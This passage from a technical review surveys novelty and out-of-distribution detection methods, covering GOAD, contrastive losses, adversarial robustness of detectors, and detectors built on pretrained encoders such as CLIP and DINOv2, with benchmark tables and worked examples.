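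Suppose, for example, that the two columns of a table always hold equal positive numbers, such as (1.5, 1.5), and the network must identify which of two maps was applied to a row. One map leaves the row unchanged and the other reverses the sign of the second number, so the network can identify the map by checking whether the signs match. For the novel row (1.5, −1.5), it gets both maps wrong because the row violates the relation that the answer depends on. For (5, 5), which preserves the relation, it gets both right, so GOAD can flag the row only if its features lie far from those of normal rows.

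Bergman and Hoshen tested GOAD on two medical datasets and one of network traffic. Arrhythmia has 274 columns of heart measurements, while Thyroid has six. The traffic data come from a simulated US Air Force network. They set the threshold to flag exactly as many rows as there are anomalies, a number a real user wouldn't know in advance. The F1 score below is therefore the percentage of anomalies caught.

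| Method | Arrhythmia | Thyroid | Traffic, attacks as normal | Traffic, attacks as anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 45.8 | 38.9 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| DAGMM | 49.8 | 47.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Auto-encoder ensemble | 51.5 | 75.0 | 92.7 | 95.9 |
| GOAD | 52.0 | 74.5 | 98.4 | 98.9 |

The one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal data, and DAGMM learns features and their density together. Attacks make up 80% of the dataset in the first traffic test, so the detector trains on attacks and has to flag ordinary connections. The second test is closer to real use. Flagging rows at random would score about 33 on either test.

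GOAD has a clear advantage on network traffic but only matches the auto-encoders on the medical data, where a linear network worked best because deeper ones overfitted. On the first traffic test, ordinary softmax probabilities did slightly better than the distance-based rule, with an F1 score of 99. Random maps were not competitive on CIFAR-10 because they scramble the order of the pixels, which a convolutional network relies on.

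Contamination also affects detection on tabular data. Yoon and colleagues report that SRR beat the best one-class detector by 22.9 F1 points on the Thyroid dataset when anomalies made up 2.5% of the training data.

### Matching the parts of a row

Internal contrastive learning, which Shenkar and Wolf introduced in 2022, applies contrastive training within a single row. It hides a group of columns and trains a network to match that group with the rest of the row, using other groups from the same row as negatives. If the bytes in a connection normally rise with the number of packets, a record with two packets and a million bytes will be hard to match. Hojjati and colleagues explain that the contrastive loss serves as the novelty score. With ten groups to choose from, a network that gives the right one a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while uniform guessing gives 2.30.

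Hojjati and colleagues also describe a method by Qiu and colleagues (2021) that learns its transformations instead of drawing them at random. Each transformed row must stay similar to the original but be distinguishable from the other transformed versions. The developer doesn't have to choose transformations by hand, but, as with UNODE's automatic choice for images, the transformations may not suit the anomalies that appear later.

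Newer detectors have since ranked highest. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared its method, TCCM, with 44 others on 47 tabular datasets from ADBench. TCCM had the highest average AUROC, followed by DTE-NonParametric, which is based on diffusion models, and LUNAR, which uses a graph network to relate each row to others. None of the three recognises transformations or matches parts of a row.

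TCCM trains a network f to output −z when given a row z and a time t between 0 and 1. The novelty score is the size of the error, ‖f(z, t) + z‖. Reversing the sign of the output gives a reconstruction of the row, so TCCM shares a weakness with auto-encoders. A network that negated every input would have zero loss and give every row a score of zero, including novel ones. TCCM's good results suggest that this rarely happens in practice, though they come from its own developers. On average, TCCM scores rows 85 times faster than LUNAR and 1,573 times faster than DTE-NonParametric.

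## Attacks aimed at the detector

Adversarial robustness can mean two things for a novelty detector. The first is noticing when someone has altered an image to fool the classifier, such as a photograph of a dog changed so that the classifier labels it a truck. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2018, and TASTE was later tested on it too. The second is giving the right answer when an attacker targets the detector itself, trying to make a dog look novel or a wolf look familiar.

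The detector must reject the altered dog in the first task but accept it as a dog in the second. A score that barely responds to small changes suits the second task and is nearly useless for the first.

A defence that withstands attacks on the classifier may therefore still fail against attacks on the detector. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, showed this with OSAD, an open-set defence that its developers had tested only against attacks on the classifier. Without an attack, OSAD separated familiar from novel images with an AUROC of 82.7%.

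| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 41.9% | 81.3% |
| Detector | 77.7% | 54.4% |

### Attack budgets

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change any colour value in an image. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. People can hardly see such a change in CIFAR-10 images.

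Results also depend on which images the attacker alters. In the earlier example, the familiar images scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the novel ones scored 0.6 and 0.3, and the AUROC was 83%. If the attacker can move any score by 0.35, raising the two novel scores to 0.95 and 0.65 reduces the AUROC to 33%. Lowering the three familiar scores as well reduces it to zero. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that altering both sets effectively doubles the attacker's budget, and they consider attacks on one set more realistic.

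### Feature distances against an informed attacker

In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. He altered 128 novel images from CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, and left the familiar images unchanged.

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.3% | 27.5% |
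| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |

The perturbation budget is less strict than it looks because Fort enlarged the 32 × 32 images to the network's input size of 384 × 384 pixels before altering them, which gave the attacker 144 times as many values to change. He found that detectors working at lower resolution were more robust, as were ensembles that average several detectors' scores.

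Azizmalayeri and colleagues used larger budgets on a vision transformer, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and eight other datasets as novel data. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Score | Budget | No attack | Familiar altered | Novel altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4/255 | 97.5 | 57.8 | 28.0 | 1.3 |
| MSP | 8/255 | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 4/255 | 99.5 | 26.0 | 57.1 | 0.4 |
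| Mahalanobis | 8/255 | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 4/255 | 95.1 | 52.6 | 49.3 | 4.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 8/255 | 95.1 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 2.5 |

The Mahalanobis score performed best without an attack but had the lowest AUROC when the attacker altered familiar images. This may be because moving a familiar image's features in almost any direction takes them further from the class mean, while a novel image's features have to move towards a mean to pass as familiar. MSP was more vulnerable when the attacker altered novel images, perhaps because raising the probability of any one class is enough to make a novel image look familiar.

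The relative distance beat the plain distance in Fort's test, but this advantage depended on the data. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered only novel images at 8/255, the relative distance again did better with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data (36.1% against 27.9%), but did worse with CIFAR-10.

Lee and colleagues had tested an informed attacker themselves, using artificial "garbage" images rather than altered photographs, and found that their input nudge helped detect these images. They also argued that such an attacker needs a lot of access, since the class means and covariance come from the training data. That requirement probably makes the attack less likely, but keeping those statistics secret doesn't make the score itself more robust.

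### Do random transformations hinder an attacker?

The GOAD paper proposed defending the detector by keeping secret which transformations the network learned. An attacker who doesn't know them has to find a change that works for many possible sets of transformations.

Bergman and Hoshen tested the idea with three networks. Networks A and B learned the same randomly chosen transformations from different starting weights, and network C learned a different random set. They altered anomalies to look normal to network A, then ran all three networks on the altered anomalies. They measured how much more often each network recognised the transformations correctly, because correct answers make an anomaly look normal.

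On CIFAR-10, each network used eight of the 72 flips, shifts and rotations. The attack raised the recognition rate by 12.8% on network A but only 3% on network C. On the network-traffic data, where GOAD uses random matrices, the increases were 3.7% on A, 1.3% on B and 0.2% on C.

The traffic figures suggest that the secret transformations account for only part of the protection. The attack lost most of its effect on network B, even though B used the same transformations as A. Attacks often work less well on networks other than the one they target. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested their detector, ATD, on images altered to fool seven other detectors. Its AUROC fell from 94.3% to 86.5% at worst, compared with 69.3% under a direct attack.

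Bergman and Hoshen also report no AUROCs for the experiment, so it is unclear how many altered anomalies would have passed as normal. They don't state the attack budget, so the result can't be compared with the other tests. Their attacker didn't prepare for a random choice of transformations. Someone who obtained the trained network and its transformations would know everything the defense keeps secret.

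### Transformation and contrastive detectors under attack

Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test a plain rotation detector or CSI. The closest method they tested was OSAD, which combines adversarial training with denoising layers, an auto-encoder and a task based on transformed images. Under attacks of size 8/255, its best AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 54.4% when familiar images were altered, 55.4% when novel images were altered and 25.1% when both were. At 4/255, the figures were 69.6%, 69.9% and 53.5%.

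OSAD's results don't isolate the contribution of the transformation task. HAT, an improved form of adversarial training without that task, did better against attacks on both sets, reaching 41.5% at 8/255, so the task isn't necessary for OSAD's level of robustness.

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) did include CSI. The attack altered both familiar and novel images, with a budget of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent without and with the attack, and RODEO is the paper's own detector.

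| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | ImageNet-30 | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 94.3 / 2.7 | 96.0 / 1.3 | 91.6 / 0.3 | 63.6 / 0.0 |
| PatchCore | 68.3 / 0.0 | 52.1 / 3.0 | 74.2 / 0.0 | 99.6 / 6.5 |
| RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 33.8 | 86.1 / 73.5 | 61.5 / 14.9 |

Over 11 datasets, CSI averaged 84.2% without an attack and 1.0% with one. Learning to distinguish an image from its rotated copies evidently gives no protection against small changes designed to distort the score. On CIFAR-10, CSI (2.7%) and the Mahalanobis detector both failed almost completely under attack, so CSI's result doesn't make it the more robust of the two.

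### Adversarial training with outliers

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer finds the most harmful change within the budget ε and trains the network on the changed image:

minimise over θ: E [ max ℓ(x*, y; θ) ], where no colour value in x* differs from x by more than ε

Training on familiar images alone leaves the network unprepared for altered novel ones. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reported that leading detectors "can fail catastrophically" when either kind of image is attacked, and proposed a training method called ALOE. ALOE adds outliers to the training data, alters both the outliers and the familiar images, and trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on the outliers.

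Like Outlier Exposure, ALOE works best if its training outliers resemble the novel images that will appear later. On CIFAR-10, a version scored with MSP had an AUROC of 84.3% without an attack and 28.7% when the attack changed both familiar and novel test images by up to 8/255 per pixel. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' ATD combines real outliers, in their case food photographs, with features produced by a generator. An encoder that has already had adversarial training extracts features from the real images, and a discriminator learns to separate those of familiar images from those of both kinds of outlier.

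ATD reached 69.3% under the same attack. Replacing its robust encoder with an ordinary one reduced this to 2.9%, so training the discriminator alone isn't enough. Without an attack, ATD scored 94.3%, about five points below the best undefended detector. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the gap was about eight points (87.7% against 95.8%). The detectors used different networks, so these gaps don't measure the effect of adversarial training alone.

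**RODEO** generates outliers close to the familiar data. It starts with words related to the class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of faults, such as "broken screw". A diffusion model then adds some noise to a familiar image and removes it, while CLIP steers the result towards one of these descriptions. The developer discards images that still match the familiar class and adversarially trains a classifier with the rest as an extra class. The logit for that class is the novelty score.

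Mirzaei and colleagues extend the Gaussian argument for UNODE to explain why the outliers should be close to the normal data. In the earlier example, moving the outliers from (4, 0) to (8, 0) raised the share of missed novel inputs from 2.3% to 50%. If an attacker can move each input by one unit, these shares become 15.9% and 84.1%. They also show that the outliers must be varied, because novel inputs may lie in any direction.

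They then kept the adversarial training the same and changed only the outliers. Each cell again gives the AUROC in percent without and with the attack.

| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 41.9 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 64.6 / 0.0 |
| Images from an early-stopped diffusion model | 29.5 / 15.5 | 76.0 / 51.1 | 43.5 / 7.2 |
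| RODEO's generated images | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 61.5 / 14.9 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as the images RODEO generates. Using generated images made a large difference on handwritten digits, which ImageNet photographs don't resemble. The generated images were still inadequate for industrial defects, even though RODEO's prompts describe broken objects.

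The CIFAR-10 result may also overstate the detector's performance. If the familiar class is "automobile", the nearby words could include "truck", which is a novel class in the test. The detector would then have trained on something close to the images it must detect.

RODEO's clean AUROC is 6.9 points below CSI's on CIFAR-10 and 17.4 points below on house numbers. These gaps don't show in the averages over 11 datasets (83.7% for RODEO and 84.2% for CSI) because RODEO does better on digits and some medical scans. The RODEO paper acknowledges that its clean performance still lags behind the best detectors.

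**COBRA** needs neither class names nor outside images. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, create outliers by distorting familiar images severely. A network trained to recognise the distortions helps to discard results that still look familiar. COBRA then applies adversarial training to a contrastive loss that singles out the "opposite pair", an image and its distorted copy:

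ℓ = −log [ (exp(s⁺/τ) − exp(s⁻/τ)) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity of two views of the same image, s⁻ is the similarity of the opposite pair, and the sum includes the positive and all the negatives. The ordinary contrastive loss lacks the subtracted term and treats the opposite pair like any other negative pair, such as a pair of different normal images.

Suppose τ = 0.5, a positive has similarity 0.9, and another normal image has similarity 0.5. If an attacker raises the distorted copy's similarity from 0.2 to 0.8, the ordinary loss increases from 0.53 to 0.82 and COBRA's from 0.81 to 2.53. Training with COBRA's loss therefore puts much more weight on keeping the distorted copy away. The COBRA paper reports a 26.1% improvement in AUROC under attack and competitive results on clean data.

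### Smoothing the score without retraining

Adversarial training is expensive and can't be added to a finished network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose ROSS, which computes an existing score on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median m. It also measures the spread σ, which is the median distance of the scores from m. If t is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed, the final score is

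S = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/σ)

The constant λ sets the size of the reward for stability. With t = 2 and λ = 0.1, an image with a median of 3 gets a final score of 4.0 if its spread is 0.1 and 3.2 if its spread is 0.5. An image with a median of 1 keeps a score of 1 however stable it is, so ROSS doesn't reward images for being consistently unfamiliar.

Stoica and colleagues report AUROCs under attack up to 40 points higher than those of earlier methods. ODIN and a newer method, PRO, each resist attacks that push the score in one direction only, while ROSS is meant to resist attacks that raise or lower it. ROSS needs no retraining, but adding more noise to make it more robust still reduces its AUROC on clean data.

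### What remains of unified detection

The Mahalanobis detector can still catch many altered images if the attacker doesn't try to evade it. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied large, visible changes that make an image unrecognisable while the classifier keeps its original answer. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images, MSP and the energy score caught none of the altered images and Mahalanobis distance caught all of them. But an attacker who accounted for the distance evaded the detector and still fooled the classifier just as often. Adversarial training of the classifier didn't help, probably because it covers only small changes.

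*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same distinction for medical scans. It found that Mahalanobis distance detects typical attacks well, but describes the method as vulnerable to attackers who adapt to its features. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) attributes this weakness to overlap between the features of altered and normal images, which no distance threshold can remove.

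Unified detection as originally conceived therefore works only against attackers who don't know about the detector. ATD, RODEO and COBRA are unified in a different sense, because they use one score to detect new classes with or without an attack. They are trained to treat altered images of known classes as familiar, so they aren't designed to report tampering. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) supports this approach and criticises earlier work for treating adversarial inputs as OOD. Detecting tampering as well requires a second score, which an informed attacker can also target.

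## What large pretrained models change

Rotation prediction, GOAD and CSI were designed to learn features from the familiar images alone. They need elaborate training tasks because a network otherwise learns little from a few thousand photographs of one class. An encoder pretrained on millions of other images starts with useful features, so the task that works best from scratch may not improve it. Its pretraining images may also include the classes that a benchmark treats as novel. For both reasons, method rankings from small networks may not hold for large pretrained ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best novelty score differed between a fine-tuned transformer and a network trained from scratch.

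### Nearest neighbours in pretrained features

*PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) starts with a detector that does no training on the familiar images. It extracts their features with a ResNet pretrained to classify ImageNet images, stores those features, and scores a new image by its average distance to the nearest stored ones. On one-class CIFAR-10, this detector reached an AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 90.1% for rotation and shift prediction. The gap was much wider on small datasets. With about ten training photographs per flower species, the detector scored 94.1%, compared with 65.9% for rotation and shift prediction. On aerial images, which look little like ImageNet photographs, the scores were 93.0% and 73.3%.

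PANDA then fine-tunes the pretrained network with the loss from Deep SVDD, which pulls the familiar features towards a centre c. If training continues for too long, novel images collapse onto the centre as well. One remedy is to stop early. Another is to add a penalty for changing important weights:

L = Σₓ ‖φ(x) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the pretrained value of weight i, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ measures how sensitive the ImageNet loss is to that weight. Weights that mattered little for ImageNet can therefore change more freely than the others. Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 score to 96.2%.

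Pretraining made rotation and shift prediction worse at detecting novelty, lowering its AUROC from 90.1% to 86.6%. The detector depends on the gap in prediction accuracy between familiar and novel images. Reiss and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on deer, which might use the antlers to tell which way is up and so fail on horses. A pretrained network can use cues that work for both animals, such as the position of the sky. In their test, pretraining raised the accuracy of rotation prediction on novel images from 51.6% to 61.3%, while accuracy on familiar images fell slightly, from 94.0% to 92.3%.

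### Why an ordinary contrastive loss damages good features

Reiss and Hoshen (2021) found in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* that contrastive training quickly made pretrained features worse. It had seemed a natural way to improve on PANDA because it had beaten Deep SVDD by a wide margin on networks trained from scratch.

A pretrained network maps images of one class to a small region of the sphere of unit-length features. The contrastive loss rewards spreading images over the whole sphere and making two views of the same image similar. Reiss and Hoshen measured both during training and found that the features spread out, but the two views became no more similar. The network was therefore losing the compact arrangement that made novel images stand out. Changing the temperature didn't prevent this.

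Their remedy is to measure angles from the centre of the familiar features instead of from the origin. Let u(x) = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ be the unit-length features of an image, and let c be the average of these vectors over the training images, computed once with the pretrained network. For two views xᵢ and xᵢ⁺ of the same image, the mean-shifted contrastive loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(u(xᵢ) − c, u(xᵢ⁺) − c)/τ) / Σₘ≠ᵢ exp(sim(u(xᵢ) − c, u(xₘ) − c)/τ) ]

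The sum runs over all other views in the batch. Apart from the subtraction of c, this is SimCLR's loss.

Suppose two dog photographs have features at angles of 10 and −10 degrees, and a second view of the first lies at 8 degrees. Measured from the origin, the two views have a similarity of 0.999 and the two dogs 0.940. With τ = 0.25 and only these vectors, the ordinary loss for the first dog is 0.58, and the network can reduce it much further only by pushing the two dogs' features apart. Measured from the centre c, at (0.985, 0), the two views still have a similarity of 0.999, but the dogs lie in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. The loss is then close to zero, so it barely pushes the dogs' features apart. In a real batch the familiar images already lie in many directions around c, so training can mainly make views of the same image agree.

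The table gives one-class AUROCs, with earlier methods for comparison. The 20 groups are the broad groups of CIFAR-100.

| Method | ImageNet pretraining | CIFAR-10 | 20 groups | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | No | 64.8% | 67.0% | 50.5% |
| Rotation and shift prediction | No | 90.1% | 80.1% | 86.0% |
| CSI | No | 94.3% | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, no fine-tuning | Yes | 92.5% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
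| PANDA | Yes | 96.2% | 94.1% | 97.3% |
| Mean-shifted loss, ResNet-18 | Yes | 94.8% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Mean-shifted loss, ResNet-152 | Yes | 97.2% | 96.4% | 99.3% |

With a vision transformer, the mean-shifted loss reached 98.6% on CIFAR-10. Much of its advantage over CSI comes from the larger network, since the two were half a point apart with an 18-layer ResNet. Adding layers didn't improve CSI, which scored 94.3% with 18, 50 or 152. Starting CSI from ImageNet weights lowered its score to 89.5%, which fits the explanation given for rotation prediction.

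The new loss also contributes less than it appears to in the table. Scaling the pretrained features to unit length, without fine-tuning, raised the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 95.8%. Müller and Hein later found that this scaling had a similar benefit for Mahalanobis distance. The loss is useful only for adapting pretrained features, and Reiss and Hoshen report no gain over ordinary contrastive losses when the network is trained from scratch.

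### Large transformers and near-OOD data

The hardest common pair at the time had CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, with a best published AUROC of about 85%. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned networks that had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes:

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
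|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet (BiT) | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Larger ResNet (BiT) | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Transformer with ResNet layers | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

The researchers also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96%, though they did not claim this was the best a person could do. The table shows that pretraining isn't enough on its own. The small ResNet did no better than the earlier record, and the larger one was as accurate as the transformers but worse at detecting novel images.

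A transformer pretrained without labels, using DINO, reached 88.8%. One pretrained with labels reached 93.1% when the researchers stopped its fine-tuning early so that its accuracy was about the same as the DINO model's. Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels. The size of the pretraining data may also matter, because a later benchmark lists DINO as trained on the standard ImageNet, which is much smaller than ImageNet-21K.

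A few labeled examples of the novel classes were enough to nearly solve the task. With one image of each CIFAR-10 class, a linear classifier on the fine-tuned features reached 98.7%, and ten images per class raised this to 99.5%. This helps a developer who already knows which novel classes to expect.

### Comparing an image with class names

CLIP was trained contrastively on 400 million images and their captions. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training pulls an image's features towards those of its own caption and pushes them away from those of other captions. A developer can therefore describe the familiar classes in words, without training images of them.

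Maximum concept matching (MCM), from Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, writes a short caption for each of the K known classes, such as "this is a photo of a dog". If I(x) is the image's feature vector and T(tᵢ) is that of caption i, the score is

S(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)/τ), with sᵢ(x) = sim(I(x), T(tᵢ))

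MCM is MSP with similarities to the class names in place of logits. The softmax is useful because the largest similarity alone can mislead. Suppose a dog has similarities of 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16 to three class names, and an unfamiliar object has 0.27, 0.25 and 0.25. The unfamiliar object has the highest single similarity, but no name fits it much better than the others. With τ = 1, the temperature Ming and colleagues normally used, the dog scores 0.356 and the unfamiliar object 0.338, so MCM correctly ranks the dog as more familiar. In an ordinary classifier, by contrast, softmax tends to hide useful differences in the logits, which is why Vaze and colleagues preferred the largest logit.

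MCM's average AUROC for detecting novel images of textures, scenes and plants was 99.8% with ten ImageNet classes, 94.5% with a hundred, and 91.5% with all thousand. A novel image is more likely to match one of the class names when the list is longer.

### Negative labels and ClusterMine

MCM compares an image only with the names of known classes. A wolf may match "dog" better than anything else on the list even though "wolf" would fit better still. Later methods add negative labels, which are words for things outside the known classes. If P is the set of text features for the known classes, N the set for the negative labels, and h the image's features, all scaled to unit length, the score becomes

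S(x) = Σ_{z∈P} exp(h·z/τ) / [ Σ_{z∈P} exp(h·z/τ) + Σ_{z∈N} exp(h·z/τ) ]

Suppose an image of a wolf has h·z/τ values of 5 for "dog", 1 for "truck" and 7 for "wolf". With only "dog" and "truck" on the list, MCM gives the image a score of 0.98. With "wolf" added as a negative label, the score is 0.12.

Fort and colleagues tested the most favourable case, in which the negative labels are the names of the classes in the OOD test set. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, this raised CLIP's AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%. Developers rarely have a list of those names, so a later method, NegLabel, searches a large vocabulary for the words least similar to the known class names. But these words may not help detect a novel class that resembles a known one, such as wolves when the known classes include dogs. Liu and colleagues use a toy dataset to show that invented negative concepts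 can also fail by falling among the known classes.

Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, removed the need for known class names as well. Their method finds names for the familiar data in a vocabulary of about 79,000 nouns and adjectives:

1. Group the unlabeled training images into several thousand clusters by their CLIP features.
2. Match each image with the word most similar to it.
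3. Let the images in each cluster vote, and keep the winning word as a positive label.
4. Treat every other word in the vocabulary as a negative label.

The vote removes words that match only a few stray images. Several clusters may get the same word, so there can be many more clusters than classes.

The table compares methods on one large CLIP model, with ImageNet as the familiar data and six OOD datasets that have little overlap with it. PLP assigns each training image its best-matching class name and trains a linear classifier on those labels.

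| Method | Needs known class names | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Yes | 92.5% | 35.2% |
| NegLabel, 10,000 negative labels | Yes | 89.3% | 42.2% |
| NegLabel, 40,000 negative labels | Yes | 92.3% | 35.3% |
| PLP | Yes | 94.5% | 27.3% |
| ClusterMine | No | 94.6% | 25.3% |

ClusterMine's AUROC is only negligibly higher than PLP's, but ClusterMine achieved it without class names. Its performance still depends on the vocabulary. With a different list of about 270,000 words that lacked many of the ImageNet names, its AUROC was 92.9%, and adding the missing names raised this to 94.1%. NegLabel with its original 10,000 words did worse than MCM, so negative labels don't always help.

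### Results by pretraining, score and kind of shift

Many benchmarks take the novel images from a different dataset, which makes the task easier for a large pretrained model. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) instead splits the classes of a single dataset into known and novel. Its benchmark covers textures, aerial images, scenes, car models and everyday objects in six visual styles. Except in the last row below, the encoder was not trained on the known classes, and nearest-neighbour distance was the novelty score. The figures are average AUROCs on novel classes in a familiar style.

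| Pretraining | Pretraining data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ImageNet | 53.3% |
| Supervised contrastive | ImageNet | 59.2% |
| CSI | ImageNet | 64.3% |
| Cross-entropy, unit-length features | ImageNet | 72.0% |
| DINO | ImageNet | 73.0% |
| Cross-entropy (BiT), unit-length features | ImageNet-21K | 76.7% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 79.8% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the known classes | 142 million images | 88.6% |

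CSI did 11 points better than SimCLR, so learning to distinguish rotated copies produced features that were useful on other datasets too. Both did worse than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CSI normally trains on the familiar images and uses its own score, so this isn't the task it was designed for. The encoders also differ in size and architecture, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss.

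The ranking changed when the known images came from five visual styles and all the test images from a sixth. The best encoder trained on standard ImageNet reached 61.7%, and DINOv2 reached 72.2%. CLIP with MCM did best, at 81.7%, because it compares test images only with class names, not with known images in different styles. MCM was less successful on new classes in a familiar style. It performed poorly with the names of textures, aerial scenes and car models, and comparing CLIP's image features directly worked much better.

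Fine-tuning helped most when the style didn't change. When it did, fine-tuning DINOv2 raised the AUROC from 71.3% to 74.8% but also raised FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%. Cappio Borlino and colleagues then averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks, which raised the AUROC to 78.6% on the new style and slightly improved results on the familiar one. The same averaging worsened results for smaller networks pretrained on standard ImageNet.

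In all these tests the known and novel images share the new style. Adaloglou and colleagues ran a test closer to the full-spectrum one, in which all the known images were restyled or corrupted. ClusterMine's AUROC was 92.5% when the known images were sketches and 88.9% when they were corrupted photographs. The best average in Guglielmo and Masana's full-spectrum test with ImageNet was 76.3%, even though that average included unchanged photographs. The OOD datasets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress. CLIP's captioned training images probably include many drawings, so a sketch of a dog may not be unusual compared with them.

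### What remains difficult

Scores on far-OOD data and the usual one-class tests are now so close to 100% that they barely distinguish methods. New classes that resemble the known ones are still hard to detect. In the single-domain tests by Yang, Kar and colleagues, unmodified DINOv2 features detected images from other domains almost perfectly but did poorly on withheld classes from the same domain. With a smaller CLIP model, ClusterMine scored 76.3% on the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 68.5% of novel ones. Two methods with other advantages, such as adapting to novel images as they arrive, did worse than ClusterMine on near-OOD data but better on far-OOD data.

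Liu and colleagues attribute part of this to the use of one feature vector for the whole image, which mostly reflects the image's main content and smooths out local differences. The same problem appears in defect detection, where the mean-shifted loss, which uses whole-image features, reached only 87.2% on MVTec AD, far below PatchCore. Fort's 2022 tests on a fine-tuned transformer showed that pretraining doesn't protect a detector from adversarial attacks either.

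### Does an object seen in pretraining count as novel?

Ming and colleagues define OOD by the task's classes, regardless of what the encoder saw in pretraining. A wolf is therefore novel to a detector whose known classes are dogs and trucks, even if CLIP has seen thousands of captioned images of wolves. This definition suits a developer who wants to reject everything outside a fixed list. Lu and colleagues put detectors based on large pretrained models in a separate category, partly because the meaning of OOD is changing with these models.

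The definition settles what the detector should flag, but a high score can still have two explanations. The encoder may represent unseen objects well, or it may recognise the supposedly novel object from pretraining. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog and several kinds of cat, so it is unsurprising that nearest neighbours in ImageNet features separate cats from dogs with an AUROC of 96%. Li, Lu and colleagues had found signs of such overlap between pretraining data and supposedly novel classes in their tests on ImageNet-OOD.

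Overlap with the pretraining data can't easily explain every good result. PANDA's features also worked on aerial images and white blood cells, which are far from ImageNet's usual subjects. The Torino benchmark uses everyday objects chosen so that their names overlap as little as possible with ImageNet's. The best ImageNet encoders scored only about 62% on these objects when they appeared in a new style, and models pretrained on much larger collections did better. But nobody screened those collections for the same objects, so the improvement could come from overlap, more varied styles or better features overall.

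A cleaner test would pretrain the same encoder twice, once with the novel classes and once without them. Splitting the data by date takes less compute. Fort and colleagues used a benchmark of bacterial DNA with known classes discovered before 2011 and novel test classes discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer on unlabeled sequences from the known classes and from a validation set whose novel classes were discovered in between. With Mahalanobis distance, the transformer reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network without pretraining. The change of architecture may account for some of the gain, but the transformer had not seen the test classes.
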